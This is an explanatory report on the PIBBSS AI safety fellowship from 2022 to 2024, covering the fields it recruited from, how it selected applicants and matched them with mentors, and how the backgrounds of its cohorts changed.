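# Academic backgrounds and selection of PIBBSS fellows, 2022 to 2024

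## What is the PIBBSS fellowship, and which fields did it want?

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship is a three-month research programme that brings people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and law into AI safety research. In *PIBBSS*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Ammann (2022) described the initiative as a way of passing knowledge "towards AI alignment from fields studying intelligent behaviour in natural systems". AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend.

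Nora Ammann and a researcher who goes by the initials TJ started the programme in 2021 and ran the first round in the summer of 2022. Ammann trained in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to Foresight Institute's profile page *Nora Ammann*, so she had already made roughly the change of field that the programme asks of its fellows. By the time it advertised the summer 2026 round, the organisation had renamed itself PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called the PIBBSS fellowship.

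A fellow is typically a doctoral student or postdoc and works full-time on one project that connects their field to AI safety. An experienced AI safety researcher, called a mentor, supervises the project. The fellows in one round form a cohort. When PIBBSS advertised the 2024 round, it said past projects included an attempt to construct a new decision theory and a paper on tort law as a check on catastrophic AI risk. PIBBSS also supports affiliates, researchers whom it selects separately and funds for six months or more. The first affiliates started in January 2024.

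### The rounds so far

According to PIBBSS's retrospective, the first round lasted twelve weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows received a stipend of $3,000 a month. Before the round began, they joined a six-week reading group on AI risk. During the round, they worked from wherever they liked, with an optional shared office in Prague and two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague.

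Ammann and Nesic (2023) invited applications for a second round in *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*. The round ran from mid-June to mid-September with 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. Everyone worked remotely for the first half, then the whole cohort spent six weeks in Prague. Ammann and Nesic also asked each fellow for three written reports and added a public symposium at the end.

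In 2024 the fellows spent the full three months at LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in London. PIBBSS did not state a total for that cohort, but listed twelve fellows by project, one of them part-time. That list is probably complete, because it brings the total for all cohorts to 50, and PIBBSS wrote in its call for 2025 that it had supported "around 50 researchers".

The 2025 round was due to run from early June to early September, but in January PIBBSS had not yet decided whether to hold it in Berkeley or London. Funding came in April. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants totaling $1,686,290 for a summer fellowship for academics. PIBBSS held the summer 2026 round in London, with a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing. It chose Cape Town for the first winter round, from November 2026 to February 2027, and planned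 for about 20 fellows.

### Why recruit outside computer science?

The founders started from the fact that the AI systems most worrying to alignment researchers, those far more capable than people, did not exist yet. In 2021, nobody could test such a system the way doctors test a drug on patients. Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access and distinguished three ways of working around it.

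Some alignment researchers experiment on present machine-learning systems, see how they fail and hope that the lessons carry over to later systems, which may be different. Prosaic alignment, which is alignment research aimed at systems built with present machine-learning methods, works this way, as does most interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Other researchers start from a theory of perfect reasoning and work out what an ideal agent would do. Much of agent foundations, theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are, takes this approach, which produces clean arguments with little empirical support. PIBBSS backed a third approach, which Ammann labelled "intelligence in the wild". It draws on what biologists and social scientists have learned about brains, ecosystems, languages and institutions, which already adapt, learn and pursue goals.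 These natural systems provide real data on intelligent behaviour, but researchers have to check that the comparison with AI holds.

Alignment researchers were borrowing from other fields well before the fellowship. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, used human evolution to explain how a training process that selects for one goal can produce a system that pursues another. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, but the humans it produced care about many other things. A model trained to get a high score might likewise end up with other goals.

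The founders set up the programme because they thought that borrowing ideas well from another field takes more knowledge than one person usually has. The borrower must know both alignment and the other field in detail, notice which concepts they share, follow the comparison far enough to test it, and know where it fails. Few alignment researchers have time to learn a second science properly, and most ecologists have no career reason to learn about alignment, but a fellow and a mentor can divide the work.

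Ecology, one of the fields in the first call, shows what that work involves. Before the first round began, the founders floated a project based on a puzzling ecological pattern. Rainforests receive a lot of energy and hold many species, many of which feed in fairly simple ways. Places with little energy have fewer species, several of which are cleverer and more flexible at finding food. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether advanced AI will consist of a few general agents or many specialised services. If computing power and commercial demand act like energy in an ecosystem, the pattern would suggest that an abundance of them favours many specialised services.

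A fellow would first have to check whether the pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas as well as in rainforest, and then whether ecologists' formal models of energy flow, metabolic rate and biodiversity help to predict how specialised each organism will be. Only then would it be worth asking whether we can learn anything about computing power from the same models, and the analogy could easily fail at that point. An animal can't change its specialism on demand, but users can set one general AI model to many different jobs by changing its instructions, so the trade-off that favours specialists in nature may barely exist in software.

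Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, took this kind of comparison as far as experiments. He had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. No single ant can plan a raid, but the colony carries one out, so testing ants one at a time would miss this ability. Lutz asked whether groups of language models might also gain abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks, and what might go wrong if they did. Nora and Dusan mention a range of experiments but no findings. The analogy is imperfect because the workers in a colony are daughters of one queen and selection has shaped the colony as a unit over millions of years, neither of which is true of a group of chatbots. Still, safety tests on one model at a time may miss dangers that appear only in groups.

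The founders expected some of this to go badly. An analogy might be shallow, which would make it useless at best and confusing at worst, and nobody can reliably tell before doing the work. People from different fields might also misunderstand each other. The founders' main safeguard was to pair a fellow who knew the source field with a mentor who knew alignment. They also let mentors decide which projects deserved a summer, and expected a few successes to make up for many failures. This seems reasonable, but a mentor excited enough about an analogy to supervise it is not the most likely person to notice that it is shallow, and the fellow who could notice is often new to alignment. Present-day language models are also a rival source of evidence. They are arguably more like future AI than any rainforest is, and the resemblance grows as models improve.

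Another argument for recruiting from outside fields holds even if the analogies fail. Nora and Dusan called the fellowship "centrally a talent intervention". They believed that many fields beyond computer science and machine learning had useful methods to contribute, and they knew of no other programme that gave people from those fields a way into technical AI safety. On this view, a physicist who becomes a good interpretability researcher is a success, even if they bring no particular idea from physics with them. This argument favours somewhat different recruits, since a strong mathematician who has never thought about brains would do, whereas the argument from analogies favours people who know some natural or social system very well. In its retrospective on 2022, PIBBSS said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

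### The fields named in each call

The founders thought in terms of systems more than university departments. Their first list was evolution and ecology, brains, languages and media, social structures and institutions, and engines. They looked for systems that had a long tradition of results but were underrepresented in alignment research. This helps explain why media studies and statistical mechanics appeared in the same advertisement.

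| Round | Fields named in the call |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Neuroscience, cognitive science, ecology, evolutionary biology, statistical mechanics, linguistics, media studies, sociology, legal theory, political economy |
| 2023 | Evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology |
| 2024 | Evolutionary biology, neuroscience, dynamical systems theory, economic, political and legal theory |
| 2025 | Evolutionary biology, neuroscience, dynamical systems theory, mathematics, philosophy, engineering |
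| Summer 2026 | Neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems, economics, political theory |
| Winter 2026–27 | Mathematics, neuroscience and cognitive science, dynamical systems theory, physics, philosophy, political and economic theory, ecology, evolutionary biology, linguistics, media studies, the humanities generally |

Every row includes evolutionary biology and neuroscience, but computer science and machine learning don't appear in the table. The closest field listed is engineering. All the lists included "and more" or its equivalent, so unlisted fields were not excluded.

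The drop from the ten fields PIBBSS named for 2022 to the four that PIBBSS (2023) named a year later probably means very little. PIBBSS had also circulated a shorter version of the 2022 call, which listed social biology, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. The 2023 list contains four of these five, so the organisers seem to have reused their short text. Ecology and media studies were in the long 2022 list, are missing from both short lists, and return in the long list for winter 2026–27, which also suggests that fields were dropped to shorten the text.

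Some changes are harder to explain by the length of the list. PIBBSS added dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, in the call for 2024 and has kept it since. Sociology does not appear after 2023, nor legal theory after 2024. Even the long winter list omits both, though the broad mention of the humanities might cover some legal scholars. It is a little odd that PIBBSS dropped law, because Nora and Dusan had counted an assistant professor of law's move into alignment among the highlights of 2023.

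Mathematics is the clearest addition. For 2025 PIBBSS wanted researchers "mostly studying complex and intelligent behavior in natural and social systems", and added people from mathematics, philosophy or engineering as a further group. For winter 2026–27 PIBBSS listed mathematics first. The order of a list is weak evidence of a shift toward mathematics, but PrincInt also advertised two-year postdocs on the mathematical foundations of interpretability alongside the summer 2026 fellowship. These were at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. An emphasis on mathematics fits the talent argument better than the original argument about natural systems.

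In 2025 PIBBSS invited social scientists a second time, through a special track that the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for. The track was for up to six fellows working on cooperation among AI systems. PIBBSS sought people from game theory, behavioural economics, network science, political science, organisational psychology and anthropology, as well as biologists who study collective behaviour. The general call for that year named no social sciences, so the funder's interest may have widened the search more than the organisers' own list did.

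The backgrounds of the first fellows, in 2022, did not fully match the fields PIBBSS had hoped to hear from. By PIBBSS's rough count of the fields in which fellows had previously trained or worked, about five of the 20 came from philosophy, which was not among the ten named fields. Legal theory was one of the ten but does not appear in the count.

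## How were applicants chosen and paired with mentors?

The number of applications is known only for the 2022 round, from a footnote in PIBBSS's retrospective. The organisers had worried beforehand about whether they could attract strong candidates from the natural and social sciences. From the application figures, they concluded that they could, although few legal and political theorists applied.

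### The 2022 round

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 121 | – | 100% |
| Invited to do work tasks | about 60 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Invited to interview | about 40 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Accepted an offer | 20 | about 50% | 16.5% |

The biggest cut came at the first stage, the written application. About 60 people got no further, compared with about 20 who left after the work tasks and another 20 after the interview invitations. Applicants with unusual CVs, whom the founders hoped to find, therefore faced most of their risk of rejection when the readers knew least about them.

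PIBBSS did not say how many offers it made. The 16.5% is the share of applicants who became fellows, so the share who received an offer may have been higher. That share can't have been much more than a third, because only about 40 people were invited to interview.

These were good odds by 2026 standards. That year Pivotal, which runs another AI safety research fellowship, put acceptance rates at programmes like its own at 1–5%, and its own rate at around 3%. But the two figures are four years apart, and in 2022 PIBBSS was advertising its first programme, largely to people outside AI safety. PIBBSS also extended the deadline to 23 January, which may mean that it wanted more applications.

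Applicants did not need to know much about AI risk. Six of the 20 fellows had almost no previous exposure to it, ten had heard of it but had not encountered the technical discussions, and four had technical exposure. So the readers had to judge most of these people on work in another field and guess how well it would apply to AI risk.

### The process by 2024

PIBBSS described its selection more fully in 2024, in reply to a donor, Ryan Kidd of MATS, which also pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Kidd had given PIBBSS $25,000 and, in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), explained the decision and expressed some reservations about how PIBBSS chose applicants.

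PIBBSS wrote in its reply that people who knew the organisation well, including board members, former fellows, mentors and long-standing collaborators, read the CVs and letters of motivation. Applicants who passed this stage did a work trial, which consisted of a research proposal and an exercise in "research consolidation", presumably pulling together existing work on a topic. Interviews came next, then matching with mentors, then the final decision. An applicant who did well in the interview could therefore presumably still miss out because no mentor suited them.

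Nora and Dusan estimated that running the 2023 fellowship took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs, split between two people, with outside collaborators helping to evaluate applications. Gavin Leech, who praised the programme on PIBBSS's fundraising page, disclosed having volunteered on the admissions team.

PIBBSS also told Kidd that it had raised its bar as it became more popular, so that the number of people passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years. This implies that applications rose and a smaller share of them passed. We can't work out how many applications there were, because PIBBSS gave neither the number who passed nor the share. In 2022, 60 people passed, but the two years may well have been 2023 and 2024, when the number could have been different.

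This number stayed level, which suggests that the organisers' time helped set the standard. Someone has to read every work trial and attend every interview, so a small team can advance only a limited number of people past the first stage, however many apply. An application good enough for 2022 might have failed in 2024 because more people were competing.

No public total of applicants has turned up for any year from 2023 to 2026. Nora and Dusan gave none in their retrospective on 2023, and neither did PIBBSS in its retrospective on 2024. When PIBBSS asked for donations on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, it mentioned an "increasingly talented candidate pool" but not its size. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, also gave no figure when it described the grants it recommended for the 2025 fellowship. The organisers may well have the numbers, since Nora and Dusan drew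 on a longer internal report and PIBBSS offered funders a full version of its report on 2024.

Given its remark about popularity, PIBBSS probably received more than 121 applications in each later round. If so, based on the cohort sizes, fewer than 15% of applicants became fellows in 2023 and fewer than 10% in 2024. The 2024 figure assumes that the list of twelve fellows is complete.

Funding also affects acceptance rates. On Manifund, PIBBSS put the cost of one extra fellow at about $30,000. Its main budget covered 20 fellows a year and its smallest covered ten. A low acceptance rate may therefore reflect limited funding as much as strong applicants.

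### Interviews that develop the project

For the first stage of the winter 2026–27 round, PIBBSS asked for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, optionally, samples of work. The remaining three stages were interviews, in which applicants would discuss their interests, develop a project proposal and find a mentor. PIBBSS told applicants they did not need a specific project in mind, and it did not list a separate work trial. Applications closed on 20 July, and PIBBSS promised final decisions by mid-September.

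In 2024 applicants wrote a research proposal as a test before the interviews. In the newer process they develop it with their interviewers, which is probably fairer to outsiders. A good ecologist who is new to alignment can't easily tell which of their ideas would be useful to the field, so a proposal written alone partly tests who has already read the alignment literature or has friends in the field. The drawback is that interviewers who help shape a proposal are then judging some of their own work.

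PIBBSS chose its affiliates differently from its fellows, mostly on their record of excellent research. It found them through personal recommendations and very limited public rounds, such as one advertised with a deadline of 5 November. Someone whom the organisers and their friends didn't know had a better chance of getting in through the fellowship.

### What PIBBSS changed after 2022

Fellows with little research experience struggled more in 2022 and needed more structure than the programme gave them. PIBBSS said it would be less likely to accept people without graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, though it still thought accepting an occasional junior fellow was worth the risk.

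Nora and Dusan reported that fellows' average research experience rose by about three years between 2022 and 2023, and PIBBSS reported a further rise in seniority in 2024. By 2025 PIBBSS was aiming mainly at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but it encouraged people with comparable experience to apply whatever their credentials. It is hard to tell how much the stricter criterion contributed to the rise without knowing the experience of rejected applicants, because more experienced people may have applied as the programme became better known.

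PIBBSS also planned to be more careful about accepting applicants with competing academic or professional commitments, which could cut into their time on the project or influence their choice of topic. The organisers suspected that academic incentives had led the 2022 fellows to aim for something like a journal paper when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner.

This partly conflicts with the preference for experience. An assistant professor usually knows more about doing research than a recent graduate, but also has a stronger reason to want a paper out of the summer. PIBBSS later accepted assistant professors in both 2023 and 2024, and one 2024 fellow was part-time. It also seems to have come to value papers more, because its retrospective on 2024 listed "more publication-ready research outputs" among the improvements on the year before. PIBBSS probably came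 to treat competing commitments more as something to ask about in an interview than as a reason to reject anyone.

The other new criterion was previous exposure to machine learning. PIBBSS said it would give this more weight only when choosing people for prosaic projects, where fellows who already knew some machine learning had done better. A philosopher working on agent foundations would not need it. The organisers could apply this criterion only once they knew roughly what an applicant would work on, which is another reason selection and matching were hard to separate. PIBBSS did not list machine-learning experience as a requirement in its calls for 2025 or winter 2026–27.

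### How fellows and mentors were matched

Mentors' interests helped define the work. For the first round, Ammann and TJ talked to mentors about which ideas from other fields interested them, and sorted the answers into six clusters, including ones on evolutionary selection and on social and economic coordination. Before the 2025 round, PIBBSS also asked potential applicants which research areas interested them, so that it could look for suitable mentors and funders in time. This should help applicants whose interests don't match those of the usual mentors.

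Only some of the pairings of fellows and mentors are public. In 2023, Abram Demski, a long-standing alignment researcher, mentored Martín Soto on decision theory, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner mentored Nischal Mainali, who used methods from neuroscience to study language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) lists Edward Hughes as the mentor of Aron Vallinder, a 2024 fellow. Vallinder had groups of language-model agents play economic games to see when stable norms of cooperation would evolve.

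Pairs could start without a finished plan. One mentor in 2023 began with a general excitement about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned this into several project ideas, then chose one of the most promising and carried it out. Another mentor said their fellow needed very little guidance and sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week.

PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, or about 1.4 fellows per mentor. The fellows had about 18 projects, because some worked together. In 2023, PIBBSS had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, or about 1.6 fellows per mentor. A handful of those fellows had no mentor, so mentors had fewer fellows on average than this ratio implies. Most mentors had one fellow and some had two.

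If we assume that no mentor had more than two fellows and no fellow had more than one mentor, then 11 fellows account for one per mentor, and the other seven were each either a mentor's second fellow or a fellow without a mentor. If four fellows had no mentor, for example, then three mentors had two fellows each, and the average mentor had about 1.3, slightly fewer than in 2022.

The idea of letting fellows work without mentors came out of the first round. In its retrospective on 2022, PIBBSS wrote that mentors were scarce across the field and considered replacing some of their time with help from the organisers, other fellows or junior AI researchers, though it expected this to be hard to do well. In 2023 the organisers let a fellow work without a mentor only if they were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently.

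Nora and Dusan judged afterwards that the arrangement had "essentially worked well". They did not say which fellows had worked alone or report their results separately, so outsiders can't compare those fellows with the rest. The test looks sensible, but it probably favoured people who already knew something about alignment, knowledge the founders had relied on mentors to supply. A fellow working alone could still get feedback from the organisers and other researchers at the retreats, though less than a mentor would normally give.

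PIBBSS did not state how many mentors it had in 2024, but there were at least nine for the twelve listed fellows, because nine answered a survey question about mentoring again. Eight of the nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to. In 2022, ten of the 14 mentors filled in the survey. Eight of the ten found the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who found it better. These results are encouraging for the supply of mentors, but the four who did not fill in the 2022 survey may have been less happy.

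### The argument over openness

Kidd had not examined PIBBSS's selection process but was not entirely confident that it was as good as it could be. MATS had found it hard to choose applicants and mentors, and Kidd thought a portfolio of speculative basic research was difficult to choose. MATS selects people to fit what established mentors want and gives less weight to applicants' own research ideas, whereas PIBBSS has to judge more ideas that no established mentor has asked for. Kidd urged PIBBSS to publish how it selected applicants and prioritised research, and to ask for feedback on both.

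Kidd's doubt was a hunch from experience elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of a problem. Stronger evidence came from Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship and had been a PIBBSS mentor and affiliate. Von Stengel called Kidd's suggestion "actually really important" and did not think PIBBSS was doing it very well. But von Stengel didn't want the AI safety community to be the only source of feedback, and hoped for a process that kept the better norms of academic research.

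When PIBBSS raised money on Manifund, its five board members were a law professor, the director of an AI safety organisation's research hub, and three doctoral students whose work covered philosophy, theoretical computer science and computational cognitive science. None of them was a biologist, although every PIBBSS call for applications has named evolutionary biology. Former fellows also read applications and may have supplied some of the missing expertise.

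Ammann and the research director, Lucas Teixeira, mostly answered Kidd's separate worry that PIBBSS was turning towards mainstream interpretability. Teixeira added that the fellowship should not be limited to projects that suited Teixeira's own research taste, because it was meant to serve the whole field. This is a reason to have several people choose the fellows, but an applicant cannot learn from it what those people are looking for.

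A recent mentor argued that a programme that takes the top 10% of applicants by competence is less likely to get the top 10% by diversity of intellectual background. The mentor saw this as a reason to value PIBBSS, which might take people whom MATS would turn down. But the same argument applies to PIBBSS as its own bar rises. We would need a count of applicants by field to see whether the higher bar has narrowed the range of people who get in.

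In its own reply, PIBBSS linked to a list of its four selection stages and said the process had worked so far but would need to be more robust if the fellowship grew. It did not explain how reviewers weighed a CV against a letter or a research proposal. Two years later, PIBBSS listed the stages in the call for the winter round itself, but still did not explain how it would score applicants or say how many people usually apply.

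## Who was in each cohort, and how did the mix of fields change?

PIBBSS published a breakdown by field only for the first cohort. For 2023 and 2024, it named the fellows and described their projects but rarely mentioned what they had studied. Any comparison across the three years therefore relies partly on the fellows' biographies and has large gaps.

### The 2022 cohort

Philosophers were the largest group, at about five of the 20 fellows (25%). PIBBSS grouped formal philosophy, which uses logic and probability theory, with philosophy of science. About four fellows (20%) came from complex systems, network theory, physics or biophysics, and about four (20%) from neuroscience or computational cognitive science. About three (15%) came from biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics, and about two (10%) from economics. About one (5%) came from chemistry and about one (5%) from computational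 social science, which uses data and simulations to study societies.

These numbers are approximate, but they add up to exactly 20, so PIBBSS seems to have put each fellow in a single group. Many fellows probably fit more than one. For example, a biophysicist counts under physics even if they study cells. If PIBBSS had moved one borderline person from philosophy to physics, physics would have been the largest group.

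The broad pattern is more reliable. About 12 fellows came from the natural sciences, including the brain sciences, and only about three came from the social sciences, although half of the ten fields in the 2022 call were about language, media or society.

Daniel Alexander Herrmann, now an assistant professor of philosophy, mentions being a fellow in 2022 and learning to connect academic philosophy with AI safety research on the home page of Principles of Intelligence, as PIBBSS is now called. Jan Kirchner credits the programme with helping a move from neuroscience into alignment. Kirchner doesn't give a year but was already a mentor in 2023, so was probably a fellow in 2022.

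Most of the cohort was new to AI risk, and only four fellows (20%) already had technical exposure. PIBBSS believed that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of the 20, largely because so many started with little or no knowledge of the field. PIBBSS didn't break these figures down by background, so we can't tell whether, for example, the philosophers already knew the arguments and the biologists didn't. A breakdown would be useful because people who are already familiar with AI risk are much easier to recruit.

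Nobody seems to have published the same figures for later cohorts. Individual cases suggest that people new to AI safety kept joining. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, writes on the Principles of Intelligence home page that the programme "gave me my start in AI safety".

### Which fields did PIBBSS reach?

Based on its 2022 applicants, PIBBSS thought it had been particularly good at attracting people from philosophy, physics and complex systems, and the brain sciences. About 13 of the 20 fellows came from these fields. It rated its outreach to biologists and computational social scientists as okay but not great, and about four fellows came from those two fields.

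PIBBSS did worst in the theoretical social sciences, which it listed as legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology. It called this a missed opportunity. The two economists in the cohort may or may not have come from these branches of economics.

The cohort closely matches this assessment, which suggests that the mix of fields depended more on who applied than on the organisers' preferences, though this is hard to confirm without a count of applicants by field. The organisers may also remember the philosophers' applications as strong because they had just accepted five philosophers.

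### Reconstructing 2023 and 2024

In the table below, fellows from 2023 and 2024 count under the field in which they had most recently studied or worked before the fellowship, based on what the fellow, an employer or PIBBSS has written about them. Fellows without such evidence count as unknown. Project topics don't count, because a fellow's project can be completely different from their training.

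A fellow's project topic is a poor guide to their academic background. Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow, studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. This is a machine-learning topic, but PIBBSS described Clarke as moving into AI safety from biomedical research.

Four of the 18 fellows in 2023 have a known background:

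- Gabriel Weil counts under law.
- Matthew Lutz counts under biology, because of earlier research on the collective behaviour of army ants.
- Cecilia Wood counts under economics. LSE's *Cecilia Wood*, a profile page at the London School of Economics, lists a master's degree in economics, another in mathematics and philosophy, and a job as an investment consultant. Wood is now doing a doctorate in economics, but started it after PIBBSS, so it plays no part in the coding. Mathematics or philosophy would also be defensible.
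- Aysja Johnson counts under cognitive science. Underline's *Aysja Johnson*, a short biography on a site for conference talks, places Johnson in the second year of graduate study at a computation and cognition lab at New York University. The biography has no date, so this assumes that Johnson was there before the summer of 2023.

Four of the twelve fellows listed for 2024, including Clarke, also have a known background. Agustín Martínez Suñé came from a PhD in computer science. Yevgeny Liokumovich was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. PIBBSS did not name the department, but wrote that a highly mathematical project suited Liokumovich's expertise, so Liokumovich can safely be counted under mathematics. Shaun Raviv counts under journalism because PIBBSS described Raviv's summer of reading and research as preparation for future journalism on AI safety.

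Of the fellows in the unknown row, Sambita Modak and Nischal Mainali, both from 2023, have the easiest backgrounds to guess. Modak ran experiments on how traits in text evolve when a language model is prompted repeatedly, and compared evolution in living things with evolution in AI systems. Mainali applied methods from neuroscience to language models. Modak probably trained in evolution or ecology and Mainali in neuroscience, but both stay in the unknown row because Nora and Dusan described only their projects.

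The other 2023 fellows whose fields are unknown are Brady Pelkey, Erin Cooper, Eleni Angelou, George Deane, Giles Howdle, Guillaume Corlouer, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Martín Soto, Ninell Oldenburg, Sammy Martin, Tom Ringstrom and Urte Laukaityte. Those from 2024 are Aron Vallinder, Baram Sosis, Euan McLean, Jan Bauer, Magdalena Wache, Mateusz Bagiński, Nadine Spychala and Wesley Erickson.

| Background at entry | 2022, organisers' count | 2023, reconstructed | 2024, reconstructed |
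|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | about 5 (25%) | – | – |
| Complex systems and physics | about 4 (20%) | – | – |
| Neuroscience and cognitive science | about 4 (20%) | 1 (6%) | – |
| Biology and biomedical research | about 3 (15%) | 1 (6%) | 1 (8%) |
| Economics | about 2 (10%) | 1 (6%) | – |
| Chemistry | about 1 (5%) | – | – |
| Computational social science | about 1 (5%) | – | – |
| Law | – | 1 (6%) | – |
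| Mathematics | – | – | 1 (8%) |
| Computer science | – | – | 1 (8%) |
| Journalism | – | – | 1 (8%) |
| Unknown | – | 14 (78%) | 8 (67%) |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 12 |

In the 2022 column, a dash means that PIBBSS did not list the field. In the other two columns, it means that nobody is known to have come from that field, though someone may have.

### Did the mix change?

The table doesn't show whether the mix of fields changed much between 2022 and 2023, because 14 of the 2023 fellows are unknown. If they were four philosophers, four physicists, three neuroscientists, a biologist, an economist and a computational social scientist, the 2023 cohort would be the 2022 cohort with one fewer philosopher, one fewer biologist, no chemist and one lawyer. But they could equally include ten computer scientists, which would make it a very different programme.

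The known cases are also a skewed sample. PIBBSS had more reason to mention a fellow's background if it was in journalism or biomedical research than if it was in philosophy, which was already common. The alumni statements on its home page may well be skewed the same way, since PIBBSS advertises its range of fields and would want testimonials that reflect it. This is probably why philosophy, the largest group in 2022, has nobody in the next two columns.

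With that in mind, here is what we can say about particular fields.

**Law** had no fellows in the 2022 count and one in 2023, the law professor Weil. PIBBSS had admitted a year earlier that it had done badly with legal theorists, but one law professor is not much evidence that its outreach improved. No lawyer is known from 2024.

**Economics** had about two fellows in 2022 and at least one in 2023. Joel Christoph, who mentions a PhD in economics on the Principles of Intelligence home page, is not on the 2023 or 2024 list, so he must have been a fellow in 2022 or after 2024.

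**Ecology** has no confirmed fellow in any of the three years, although the first call included it. One or more of the three biologists in 2022 could have been ecologists. Lutz's work on ants is close to ecology, and Modak may be a better example.

**Mathematics** and **computer science** each have one confirmed fellow, both in 2024. The mathematics fellow fits the later calls, in which PIBBSS began to name the field for 2025. The computer science fellow is more surprising, since the programme set out to recruit from other fields. Either field may have been represented earlier, though. A mathematician who worked on networks could have been counted under complex systems in 2022, and Wood had studied mathematics before economics.

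Groups this small also change a lot by chance. Suppose one in twenty suitable applicants is a lawyer and PIBBSS chooses without regard to field. A cohort of 20 would have no lawyer about 36% of the time, and a cohort of 12 about 54% of the time. Having no lawyer in 2022, one in 2023 and perhaps none in 2024 could therefore easily happen without any change in recruitment. A single acceptance can also look like a trend, because one fellow was 5% of the cohort in 2022 and 8% of the list in 2024.

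The organisers' impressions are better evidence than the table because they knew everyone's background. Nora and Dusan wrote that most of the 2023 fellows' work focused on natural rather than social systems. Weil's work on tort law and Oldenburg's simulations of agents learning a community's rules were among the exceptions. Nora and Dusan still thought there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems. They attributed the focus on natural systems to PIBBSS having attracted more interest from people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

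Their remark is about the work, so it doesn't settle what the fellows had studied. But the explanation is about people, and it mostly repeats the pattern of 2022. The main difference is evolutionary theory. PIBBSS had rated its outreach to biologists as only okay the year before, so biologists may have become easier to recruit, while social scientists apparently had not.

This sort of imbalance can sustain itself, because former fellows read applications and tell colleagues about the programme, and a neuroscientist mostly knows other neuroscientists. In 2025 PIBBSS offered $300 for each referral who became a fellow, which probably brought in more people but may also have favoured fields that were already well represented. It announced the payment together with the track on cooperation among AI systems, whose funder wanted expertise in collective behaviour, so the two measures may have worked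 against each other.

After the 2024 round, PIBBSS planned to "better balance technical and theoretical diversity in future cohorts". It called the variety of research directions the programme's usual strength, so the organisers seem to have found the 2024 cohort a little unbalanced. They didn't say which side was overrepresented, but they had noticed more work on present-day machine-learning systems than in 2023, which suggests that the technical side had grown. As Clarke's case shows, though, a narrower range of projects doesn't have to mean a narrower range of backgrounds.

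### More senior fellows

The clearest change is in research experience. Nora and Dusan reported that the average had risen by three years since 2022, but they did not give the average itself. They described the typical 2023 fellow as a late-stage doctoral student, a postdoc or someone equivalent.

The description of the typical fellow suggests that most of the cohort was further along than the 2022 fellows. The three-year rise in average experience isn't enough to show this, because in a group of 18, three researchers with 18 years more experience than the 2022 average could account for all of it. The cohort still included junior people such as Wood, who had not yet started a doctorate.

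PIBBSS gave no figure for the further rise in seniority in 2024. It wrote of attracting "senior academic talent", but also of helping early-to-mid-career researchers move into AI safety, so "senior" means something like a postdoc or an assistant professor, not a department head. PIBBSS credited the fellows' more sophisticated and complete research to their seniority. That may be right, but the 2024 fellows also spent all three months in a shared office, unlike the 2023 fellows.

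The preference for experience may also have affected the mix of fields. Biologists, neuroscientists and physicists often spend several years as postdocs, when a funded summer on a new subject is fairly easy to fit in. Lawyers and economists more often go straight from their training into a permanent or tenure-track job. If this pattern holds, a programme aimed at late-stage doctoral students and postdocs will find more candidates in the natural sciences, whatever fields it names in its call. PIBBSS has not published anything that would test this.

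### The cohorts of 2025 and 2026

The table leaves out 2025 and summer 2026 because no list of fellows could be found for either. The number of alumni gives a rough idea of the size of the 2025 cohort. PIBBSS (2026) mentioned over 73 alumni in the call for its first winter round, and the first three cohorts add up to 50 people. If the 73 are all former fellows and do not include the summer 2026 fellows, the 2025 cohort had about 23 people. The figure might include affiliates, in which case the cohort was smaller.

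Principles of Intelligence also advertises a separate six-week residency in London on applied mathematics, run with a group called Iliad, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. Some mathematicians who might have applied for the fellowship may now choose the residency instead, so a future cohort with few mathematicians would not show that the organisation had lost interest in them.

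## Which backgrounds carried over well, and how much machine learning should a cohort include?

After the 2022 round, PIBBSS judged how well the projects had gone in each of six research areas. It did not do the same for the fellows' original fields, so its findings are only indirect evidence of which backgrounds were useful.

| Research area, 2022 | Fellows | Projects | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
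| Agent foundations | about 5 (25%) | 4 | What agency, optimisation and cognition are |
| Alignment of complex systems | about 4 (20%) | 3 | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many parts |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 (10%) | 2 | How minds work, and the moral status of artificial ones |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 (25%) | 5 | Ideas from other sciences applied to machine learning |
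| Ethics of machine learning | 2 (10%) | 2 | Effects of AI on knowledge and society |
| Experimental prosaic alignment | 2 (10%) | 2 | Experiments and engineering with machine learning |
| Total | 20 | 18 | |

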